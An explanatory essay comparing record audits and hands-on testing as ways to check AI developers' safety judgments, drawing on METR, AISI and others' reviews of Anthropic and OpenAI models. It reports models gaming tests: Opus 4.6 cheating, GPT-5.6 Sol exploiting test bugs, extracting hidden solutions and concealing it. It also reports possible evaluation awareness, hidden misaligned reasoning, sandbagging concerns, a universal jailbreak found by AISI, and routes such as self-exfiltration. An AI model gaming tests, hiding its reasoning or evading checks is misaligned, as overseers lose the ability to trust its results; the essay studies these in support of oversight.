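# Checking AI Developers' Expert Judgments: Auditing Their Records or Having Outside Experts Test the Model

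## What is a tacit judgment about a model, and what are the two ways to check it?

Companies that build advanced AI models have to decide whether each new model is safe enough to use inside the company and to release to the public. They base that decision partly on scored tests and partly on the opinions of people who have worked with the model. Outsiders have a hard time knowing how good those opinions are. To check them, outsiders can audit the developer's record of how it reached its view, or independent experts can test the model and reach their own.

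In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one of its entry-level researchers. The question matters because models that automate AI research could speed up AI progress dramatically, and Anthropic counts that among the possible routes to catastrophe. The company had automated tests for such abilities. But according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), most of those tests were saturated: models now scored at or near the maximum. So Anthropic based its answer, which was no, mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models.)

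Anthropic's answer is a tacit judgment, a conclusion about a model that rests on experts' experience and impressions. Nobody can get it directly from a test score or a written rule.

### Thresholds, system cards and risk reports

Developers make these judgments under a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers they will look for and what they will do if they find them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two stages. The developer first assesses whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help with making biological weapons. If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

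Some thresholds are worded so that applying them requires judgment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the one that Anthropic has used for AI research since July 2026. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has to judge what to expect and what is plausible, because no test produces a score for either.

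The public learns of the results mostly from two kinds of document. A system card is released with a model and describes its tests and safety findings. A risk report is a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger the developer's models pose. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) consists largely of eight numbered claims and the support for each. One claim is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic gives four supporting claims for it, drawing on evidence such as its experience with earlier models, and none is stronger than "unlikely". It takes expert judgment to decide how much weight each deserves and whether together they justify "very unlikely".

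### Why high scores push developers back on opinion

A test of simple skills is most useful while models fail it. A model that cannot fix a short program cannot run a research project either, so a low score is enough to rule out that ability. A perfect score is much weaker evidence that a model can do research, because research takes weeks and involves deciding what is worth doing, while a test task is usually shorter and has a clear answer.

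Evaluators can write harder tests, but models have been catching up with those too. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do (METR, 2026). METR would have had to develop more hard tasks to find that limit by testing alone. By November, its staff were describing the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the title of an update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

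Saturation also hides differences between models. The research group Epoch AI gives an example from cybersecurity. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. The gap was hard to see from benchmark scores alone in the first comparisons, because many of the scores were close to the maximum. It became clear once newer, harder benchmarks came out.

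Mythos Preview raised the same difficulty for AI research. It beat top human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. In the model's system card, Anthropic nonetheless concluded that it had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The main reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. "We hold this with less confidence than for any prior model," Anthropic wrote, adding that the basis for the judgment was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

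Judgments about weapons have also become less certain. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic decided that the model did not cross the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September, a version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful was tested on a simulated influence campaign, and it scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic pointed out that the evaluation "appears saturated" and relies on simulation, so somebody still had to decide what the score meant.

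In November the judgment became partly a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the AI research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its share prospectus, the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on anything it had seen current models do. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

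All these examples come from Anthropic. They are no reason to think that other developers' judgments are any firmer.

### Procedure, reasoning and conclusion

Someone checking a judgment may ask any of three questions. Did the developer follow its procedure, for instance by running the tests and consulting the people its framework names? Does the evidence support the conclusion? Is the conclusion true of the model?

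The two checks can give different answers. A company can follow every step of its framework and still be wrong about the model, and a poorly argued report can still have the right conclusion. For example, in the summary of its original review of the Opus 4.6 judgment, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR grades each major claim separately for adequacy of information, analytical rigor and agreement, so it can agree with a claim that it finds poorly supported. It has no separate grade for whether the developer followed its procedure.

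Sometimes a reviewer accepts one part of the conclusion itself but not another, so asking only whether the reviewer agreed can miss part of the result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the August report, endorses Anthropic's view that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

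### Record audits and hands-on reassessments

In a record audit, an outsider examines the documents, survey answers, data and interviews that show how a developer reached a judgment. Audits vary in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers also read a draft of the company's internal review, asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions, sent follow-up questions and interviewed key employees.

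Access to a developer's private documents can change what a reviewer concludes. In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version, which METR read, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

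In a hands-on reassessment, outside experts use and test the model themselves to reach their own judgment on the same question. METR did this with Mythos 5 but still relied on tacit judgment. Its tests found no upper limit, so it weighed the results together with past trends and a little information from Anthropic, and decided that the model was "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR (2026) began its verdict on whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research with "We are uncertain". When tests can't settle the question, a hands-on reassessment still only gives the public a second expert opinion, though a valuable one because the experts are independent and have seen the model at work.

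Many assessments combine the two methods. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background trends and on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member. It also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few supplementary tests of its own.

Three outside assessors matter most here. METR is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access to their models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests leading models before and after release. Its American counterpart, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), works under voluntary agreements with developers to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security. It was originally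 the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, before taking its present name.

### The Frontier Model Forum's kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessments into more categories, by function, and does not rank them. Three kinds serve what it calls confirmation, which means checking a developer's work on the developer's own terms.

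In replication, assessors rerun the developer's tests, ideally with the same prompts, the same scoring and a near-identical version of the model. This can expose errors in the original testing, or results that shift with small changes in a prompt. In a methodology review, assessors judge whether a test measures what it should, without running it. For example, a quiz about pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology but be poor evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Such a review will miss errors that arise only when the test is running. In a holistic review, assessors follow the whole argument from evidence to safety conclusion, looking for unstated assumptions or places where the developer has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The weakness of a holistic review is that documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it works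 in practice.

Open-ended assessment belongs to a separate function, robustness. The assessors choose or develop their own methods and apply them to the model. The Forum notes that agreement between independent parties who used different methods strengthens confidence, but also that such work takes a lot of time and that people with both the testing skills and the subject knowledge are scarce. (Robustness also covers attempts to break a model's safeguards, which bear less on the judgments at issue here.)

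The Forum does not match its categories to the questions of procedure, reasoning and conclusion, but the match is fairly direct:

| Kind of assessment | Was the procedure followed? | Was the reasoning sound? | Is the conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Yes, for the tests it repeats | No | Only where those tests settle it |
| Methodology review | Partly, from the test designs | Yes, for the choice and design of tests | No |
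| Holistic review | Partly, from the documents | Yes | Only with evidence from elsewhere |
| Open-ended assessment | No | No | Yes, as far as the assessor's methods reach |

Replication is of little use for checking a tacit judgment, because assessors can repeat a test but not the months that a company's engineers spent working with a model. The remaining options are methodology reviews and holistic reviews, which are both record audits, and open-ended assessment, which is hands-on reassessment when the assessors test the model themselves.

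### Criticising the developer's case or building another

METR draws a different distinction, based on who makes the argument. When it announced its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, it said that the company had set out the evidence and arguments and METR had criticised them. It contrasted this with a "holistic assessment", in which a third party makes its own case for risk or safety. That term is easy to confuse with the Forum's "holistic review", which means a critique of the developer's case.

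An independent case need not involve much testing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's own answer on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on internal performance data, figures on computing and staffing, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. It used the kind of material that a record audit uses, but made its own estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

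Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She thinks the field most needs far more concrete evidence, which outside investigators can help produce and should publish as fully as possible. Her objection applies more to record audits, because an auditor of reasoning needs a definite claim to audit. Assessors who test a model themselves can choose a more precise question than the developer did, though their results may then not answer the developer's question.

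## What can an outsider learn from the developer's record of its reasoning?

A record audit needs a written argument to examine. Anthropic wrote one in the summer of 2025, partly as practice. Its safety policy would require a full written case about misalignment once a model passed a threshold that none had yet reached. According to the report, the company had never completed such a case before and knew of none from another developer. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in use, was very low but not negligible.

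METR reviewed this report between August and October 2025, and described its procedure in enough detail for a reader to follow each step.

### Obtaining the argument and finding the claims that carry it

Anthropic first gave a small METR team its whole argument, in both the unredacted draft and the version meant for the public. It also shared a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence it had used internally to conclude that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. METR could ask questions in a shared Slack channel and had permission to talk to Apollo Research, an evaluation firm that had tested an early version of the model.

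Access to the unredacted text can matter a good deal. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 report said that AI had not yet sped up research by a factor of 2, but METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

An outsider next has to work out which claims the conclusion depends on. Anthropic had considered nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's control. It made three general claims that counted against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or evidence of what it had done on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable from one interaction to the next.

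Each claim rested on several kinds of evidence, and METR complained that it could not tell which mattered most. It wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning any evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. Outsiders can usefully ask this of any tacit judgment, because they have very little to check if the experts cannot name an observation that would change their minds.

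### Grading evidence and reasoning separately

METR graded 16 claims for information, reasoning and agreement. It rated an issue minor if it was very unlikely to affect the report's key conclusion, significant if it cast meaningful doubt on a claim without overturning that conclusion, and critical if it was likely to affect the conclusion. METR found no critical issues, agreed with 14 of the claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

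Grading a claim's reasoning and information separately shows which of the two needs work. On the poisoning of training data, METR found the reasoning sufficient but the information incomplete, because Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of such an attack. The difficulty probably depends on the company's precautions. METR thought current models could conceivably carry out this kind of sabotage if there were no precautions. More information from Anthropic could settle how difficult the attack would be.

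For the claim about hiding, by contrast, METR had enough information but did not accept the inference. Anthropic assumed that a model with a deceptive motive would have to plan its deception in words, and so would leave traces. METR replied that training might teach a model to act on a motive without putting it into words, much as people act on instinct. METR thought this was unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, but Anthropic had not ruled it out.

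The company had missed this alternative explanation. METR also found overclaiming. Users could easily trick Opus 4 into ignoring its rules, and Anthropic had cited this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR saw barely any connection between the two. Anthropic had also pointed to trials in which auditors found bad behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR objected that the planted behavior was so broad and easily triggered that finding it proved little about subtler kinds. A careful reader can make criticisms like these without access to the model.

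### The assurance checklist

Some of what METR needed to know was not in the draft. Early in the review, it sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR had used a similar checklist in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test and monitoring results were not misleading.

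Most of the items concern facts that outsiders would struggle to establish by testing. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability;
- the model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between the words it produced, where no one could read its reasoning;
- at no point in training had anyone seen the model underperform on purpose in a test;
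- METR's access was good enough to bring out roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally;
- Anthropic had not penalized the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behavior in its reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer.

A false assumption on this list could undermine a whole set of test results. If a developer has trained a model to conceal a skill, for example, a low score is no evidence that the model lacks it. METR has not published Anthropic's answers, apart from what it disclosed about reasoning traces.

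That item led to the most important finding of the review. Developers read reasoning traces for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for expressing bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its traces, and a clean trace is then much weaker evidence that it has none. Anthropic first said that the training pressure on the traces had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

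Anthropic attributed the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only when METR asked. METR used the corrected answer to support its objection that Opus 4 might have learned to hide misaligned reasoning. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the exercise had supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models, meant to make their reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

Anthropic's own staff found the evidence of the training pressure after METR asked a precise question and did not settle for the first answer. This approach works when a company is mistaken about itself and willing to look again, but it would work less well on a company that already knew the answer and preferred not to disclose it.

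In other follow-up questions, METR asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, and about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model. Anthropic shared evidence on both. It also explained how it estimated the growth in effective computing power between models, a measure that counts improved methods as well as extra hardware. METR could not directly verify those estimates.

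### Interviews with staff

After reading the checklist answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Those employees would have to answer from their own knowledge instead of repeating, deliberately or not, what the company had told METR, so a discrepancy with the checklist answers would be informative.

Anthropic posted an open call on Slack for volunteers who knew the relevant subjects, and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. METR was able to interview only one employee, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers.

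One consistent interview is weak evidence. Suppose that one in five of the staff who know the facts would contradict a false answer. A single interview would then expose the falsehood 20% of the time. Interviewing ten of these staff, picked at random, would expose it about 89% of the time if they answered independently. Ten interviews might do worse in practice, because volunteers are not a random sample and colleagues who share an interest in the answer may not answer independently.

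### Revising the report and publishing the disagreements

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 and 9. The two lists are not directly comparable, because some of the final issues were new and Anthropic had also addressed points that METR raised in conversation. Still, the drop suggests that the review considerably improved the report.

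Some revisions clarify an argument or correct a fact without changing the model, so the change in the count doesn't show that Opus 4 became half as risky or that METR's confidence in its safety doubled. The earlier count is still worth publishing, because a reader who sees only the final text can't tell how much of its quality comes from the developer's own judgment and how much from the reviewer's corrections.

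METR agreed overall that the risk was low, and published its remaining disagreements along with that conclusion. Anthropic's internal review team also endorsed the risk assessment but doubted parts of the argument. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism from either team and thought more time and discussion could have settled some of them, but they chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

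### The review of Opus 4.6

Anthropic sent METR its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, on February 11, 2026. This time METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. In its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it had more doubts about the argument and raised two major objections.

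METR had concerns about the tests Anthropic used to look for misaligned goals. It thought Opus 4.6 might recognize many of the scenarios as artificial, which is called evaluation awareness, and so might behave better in the tests than it would elsewhere. Anthropic had not studied in depth how much this affected the results. METR also knew of misbehavior that the tests had missed, so they might have missed something worse too. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though its checks on the two models were not identical.

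METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The main evidence was the same survey of 16 staff members that Anthropic used for its judgment about automating AI research, which METR reviewed separately. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with the model's system card, which reported that three had at first said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but it could not tell how much without a fuller description.

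This is a strong example of a record audit finding a problem that testing the model would not have revealed. The five original answers were in a public document, but someone had to compare the two documents to see that "0 of 16" overstated the agreement.

METR learned other facts of this kind by questioning Anthropic privately. Anthropic had automatically scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them, and that staff had briefly reviewed those and found nothing more worrying. With this and other information, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in its tests of whether Opus 4.6 could do suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than reported. That was slightly reassuring about Opus 4.6,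 but it made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the company's other experiments.

METR still agreed about the risk, partly because of evidence outside the record. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident otherwise. This evidence doesn't depend on anything Anthropic wrote, but it became available only because Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have supported the decision to do so. It is also much better evidence about harm that people would notice than about quiet sabotage.

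Anthropic sent METR a revised version of its report on March 3. METR's updated *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* no longer lists two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic's central argument treated reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the main source of misalignment and neglected earlier stages of training. METR raised its grade for that claim from "mostly agree" to "agree". It was still uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, and it kept both of its major objections.

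METR advised readers to refer to the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This advice seems right for judging a developer's own reasoning, since the second review covers an argument that METR had already helped to fix.

### What the record leaves out

An auditor can point out that evidence is missing but usually can't supply it. In the 2025 report, Anthropic based its argument partly on the absence of worrying incidents, and METR recommended that it put more effort into gathering and documenting such incidents. If a company hasn't looked hard for incidents, a record without any could mean that none happened or that nobody noticed them. In 2026 METR found that Anthropic lacked direct measurements of how well Opus 4.6 could reason without leaving readable traces when pushed to its limits, and METR could not have obtained those measurements by reading more.

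Impressions that nobody wrote down are a bigger problem for tacit judgments. A survey answer may record that an engineer thinks a model can't replace a junior colleague, but not the failures that convinced the engineer, some of which they may have forgotten or never been able to describe. An interviewer can recover only some of these by asking for examples, so an auditor who finds the written reasons thin cannot tell whether the judgment was poor or only poorly explained.

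Written reasons may also come after the decision. The pilot report concerned models that were already deployed, so it was a new argument about their risk and could not be a record of how Anthropic had decided to deploy them. This isn't dishonest, but people who already know their conclusion tend to find support for it, and the reasons they write down may not be the ones that led them to it. Documents from the time of the decision are better evidence of the actual reasons. METR did have some of these, including the internal evidence behind the autonomy ruling.

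### Could a developer game the review?

A developer could also lie. METR acknowledges that its reviews are not a strong form of oversight. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any of the companies could have dropped out silently. METR depends on good relations with them, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. In June, METR (2026) warned readers not to take its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

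These admissions concern independence and publication more than lying, but the 2025 review also had few defenses against lying. METR could not verify the computing estimates, it interviewed one person, and the most consequential correction came from Anthropic's own investigation. A company determined to game such a review could probably have done so by answering the checklist falsely and leaving out the documents that contradicted its answers.

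Auditors can make lying harder and riskier, though not impossible. A false answer about training is hard to keep up when many engineers know how the training worked. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's checklist answers, so that anyone who knew better could object. It also asked whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of violations related to sabotage risks. Letting staff read the answers makes it harder to find interviewees who haven't seen them, so an auditor would do better to interview staff first.

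Records made at the time also make it harder for a company to misrepresent its reasons to an auditor. The company would have to account for its emails, test logs and meeting minutes, and altering those is more serious than writing a misleading summary.

This depends on employees being willing to speak. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list reasons they might not be. Employees may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up would change anything, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or stand to gain financially from a release. A written admission that the company knew of a danger could also be used against the company in court. The paper recommends private interviews with credible anonymity, anonymous reporting channels, strong whistleblower protection, and clear guidance on what staff may tell a reviewer.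 Employees do occasionally tell an auditor about problems they haven't reported to senior management.

### What compliance reviewers would examine

Homewood and colleagues proposed compliance reviews, which are narrower than METR's reviews. In a compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company is following its own safety framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commissioning such reviews when their paper came out in May 2025.

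The paper sorts the information that a reviewer might use into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer can learn | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | System cards, organization charts, board minutes, interviews with executives | Who is responsible for safety and what the company intends to do | Too general to reveal most failures in practice |
| Procedural | Internal reports, process documents, approval emails, request tickets | Whether the promised processes exist and what happened in particular cases | Leaves out culture, tacit knowledge and unwritten norms |
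| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, casual conversations, message threads, walkthroughs of a task | How people really do the work, including what nobody has documented | Takes a lot of staff time and exposes sensitive information |
| Technical | Test results, monitoring systems, logs, the reviewer's own tests of models | Whether the company's claims match data from its systems | Needs specialist skills and computing power, and risks theft or misuse |

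One proposal has three levels of review. A minimal review would use only structural sources. A more ambitious one would add procedural sources and staff interviews, and a comprehensive one would use all four tiers, including some hands-on testing.

The minimal version would be close to useless for a tacit judgment. Board minutes might show that the directors had heard the experts' conclusion, but not how the experts had reached it. The operational tier is the most promising, because a reviewer who sits in on the meetings can hear reasons and doubts before anyone has edited them for a report. Access of this kind has begun to appear. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" by October. Even with this access, staff who know a reviewer is present may be careful about what they say, or have the difficult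 conversations elsewhere.

A reviewer also has to turn the framework's promises into something checkable. The simplest way is to grade each promise as written, but a vague promise can be impossible to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. Anthropic would comply with that whether or not it consulted anybody. The researchers suggest that companies state the conditions under which they must consult outside experts.

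Alternatively, the company can break a promise down into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. To keep a model's safety argument accurate after release, a company might name two people to monitor the argument and review possible threats every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. This works well for routine duties but less well for judgment, because the two people can complete each quarterly review on time and still misread the evidence.

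The last option is to grade how mature a process is on a five-level scale. The paper's example is a promise to forecast when models will reach capability thresholds. At the lowest level, the company makes few or no forecasts. At the fourth, it tracks the accuracy of its staff's forecasts and of its own, and at the fifth, a reviewer can recalculate the scores. This option comes closer than anything else in the proposal to checking the quality of expert judgment, rather than whether anyone asked for it. It only works if experts write down predictions that can turn out wrong, and METR complained in its Opus 4.6 review that Anthropic had made relatively few of those about the long tasks the model could complete.

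## What can outside experts learn by testing the model themselves?

Assessors with access to a model can make measurements that an auditor would have to request from the developer. They may also notice abilities that nobody thought to test for, but they still need tacit judgment to decide what their results mean.

### How assessors form a view

The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, so tests of that version alone may reveal little about what the model can do. Assessors therefore often ask for a second version that refuses less. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), AISI and CAISI each received two saved versions (checkpoints) of GPT-5.5 before its release in April, one that represented the launch model and one that refused less.

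Outside specialists who test a model themselves can question it freely and follow up on anything that looks odd. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, did this with two early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 during an eight-day assessment. It found that the models' experimental planning was in line with ambitious post-doctoral projects, and that they consistently recognized high-risk requests and gave only brief, high-level answers to them. CAISSI's cybersecurity specialists also tested the model and saw a marginal increase in ability over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. That finding is the specialists' impression, and OpenAI's system card gives no score for it.

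Assessors also bring their own tasks, which helps because a developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on tests the developer already knows. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, both use short tasks that need a single skill and long ones that need many. GPT-5.5 solved all of Irregular's short challenges but only 7 of its 11 long scenarios, with an average success rate of 26% on the long ones.

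A first attempt rarely shows the best a model can do, so assessors vary the prompts and tools and let the model work for longer, a process called elicitation. AISI let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) on each attempt at a short task and up to 100 million on a long one. AISI has also published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a tool that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

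Someone then has to read the transcripts, because a model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have refused or run into a broken tool. SecureBio could conclude little from one of its task-based tests because GPT-5.5 refused so often. Successes can also mislead if the model cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Assessors who can see the model's reasoning traces may be able to tell whether it meant to cheat or misread the instructions.

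Finally, the assessors have to judge what the results mean. GPT-5.5 got all the way through one of AISI's simulated company networks in 1 of 10 attempts. AISI judged that this might indicate an ability to attack small, weakly secured company networks without human help, once someone had gained access to them. There is no rule for drawing that conclusion from the result, so AISI's experts had to weigh one success against what the simulation left out. Other experts might have weighed them differently.

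A hands-on reassessment can therefore replace one unrecorded judgment with another. To avoid this, assessors can keep the kind of record they would want from a developer, covering the version they tested, every attempt at elicitation (including failed ones), each expert's view before the group discussion, and what result would have changed their conclusion. The public may get far less detail than this. OpenAI's card gives CAISSI's finding on biology in one sentence: its tests did not indicate a broad increase in abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful.

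### GPT-5.5

OpenAI's safety framework has two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

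OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High but not Critical. The model passed 14 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks. But it produced no complete working exploit in OpenAI's most open-ended test, which targeted widely used, hardened software. OpenAI thought the main bottleneck was the model's judgment about which flaws to pursue and how to turn them into attacks.

AISI's tests broadly fitted this rating. GPT-5.5 was the strongest model overall on AISI's short hacking tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error. It solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The 32-step network attack that GPT-5.5 completed in one of ten attempts would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, and GPT-5.4 had not completed it. GPT-5.5 failed on a separate simulation of an industrial control system.

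A later news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gives GPT-5.5's score on the 32-step network as 3 out of 10. The figures need not conflict, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds.

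A model that rarely succeeds in attacking a weakly defended network probably can't reliably succeed against hardened ones, so AISI's results lend OpenAI's rating some support. They don't confirm it, because AISI's simulations left out many real defenses and so didn't directly test whether GPT-5.5 meets the definition of Critical. The results mostly added to what OpenAI had found.

AISI corrected OpenAI about the model's cyber safeguards. In six hours, its experts developed a universal jailbreak, a general way past the safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. It reports that the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from other outside testing campaigns, and its internal advisers judged the safeguards sufficient. This is some evidence that the fix worked, but AISI couldn't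 verify the final setup because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration fault.

This finding depended much less on tacit judgment than AISI's view of what GPT-5.5 could do to a company network, because one working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. If AISI had found no jailbreak in six hours, its experts would have had to judge how strongly that suggested the safeguards worked.

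### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, of which Sol is the most capable. In their system card, OpenAI rated all three High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk. It rated none High for AI self-improvement, a level the GPT-5.5 card equates with a good mid-career research engineer.

METR tested Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, access to the raw reasoning traces, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire. METR set out to measure Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human.

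The answer depended on how METR counted cheating. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, or about a day and a half of human work, if METR counted cheating attempts as failures. If METR counted them as successes, it was over 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks, which is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. METR did not regard either figure as a robust measurement.

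GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested. It exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, then tried to hide what it had done, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

METR's measurement therefore couldn't confirm or correct OpenAI's self-improvement rating. The lower figure would make the rating easy to accept, while the higher one would cast doubt on it. But METR also found something about the model's behavior that anyone relying on Sol's test scores, including OpenAI, needs to take into account.

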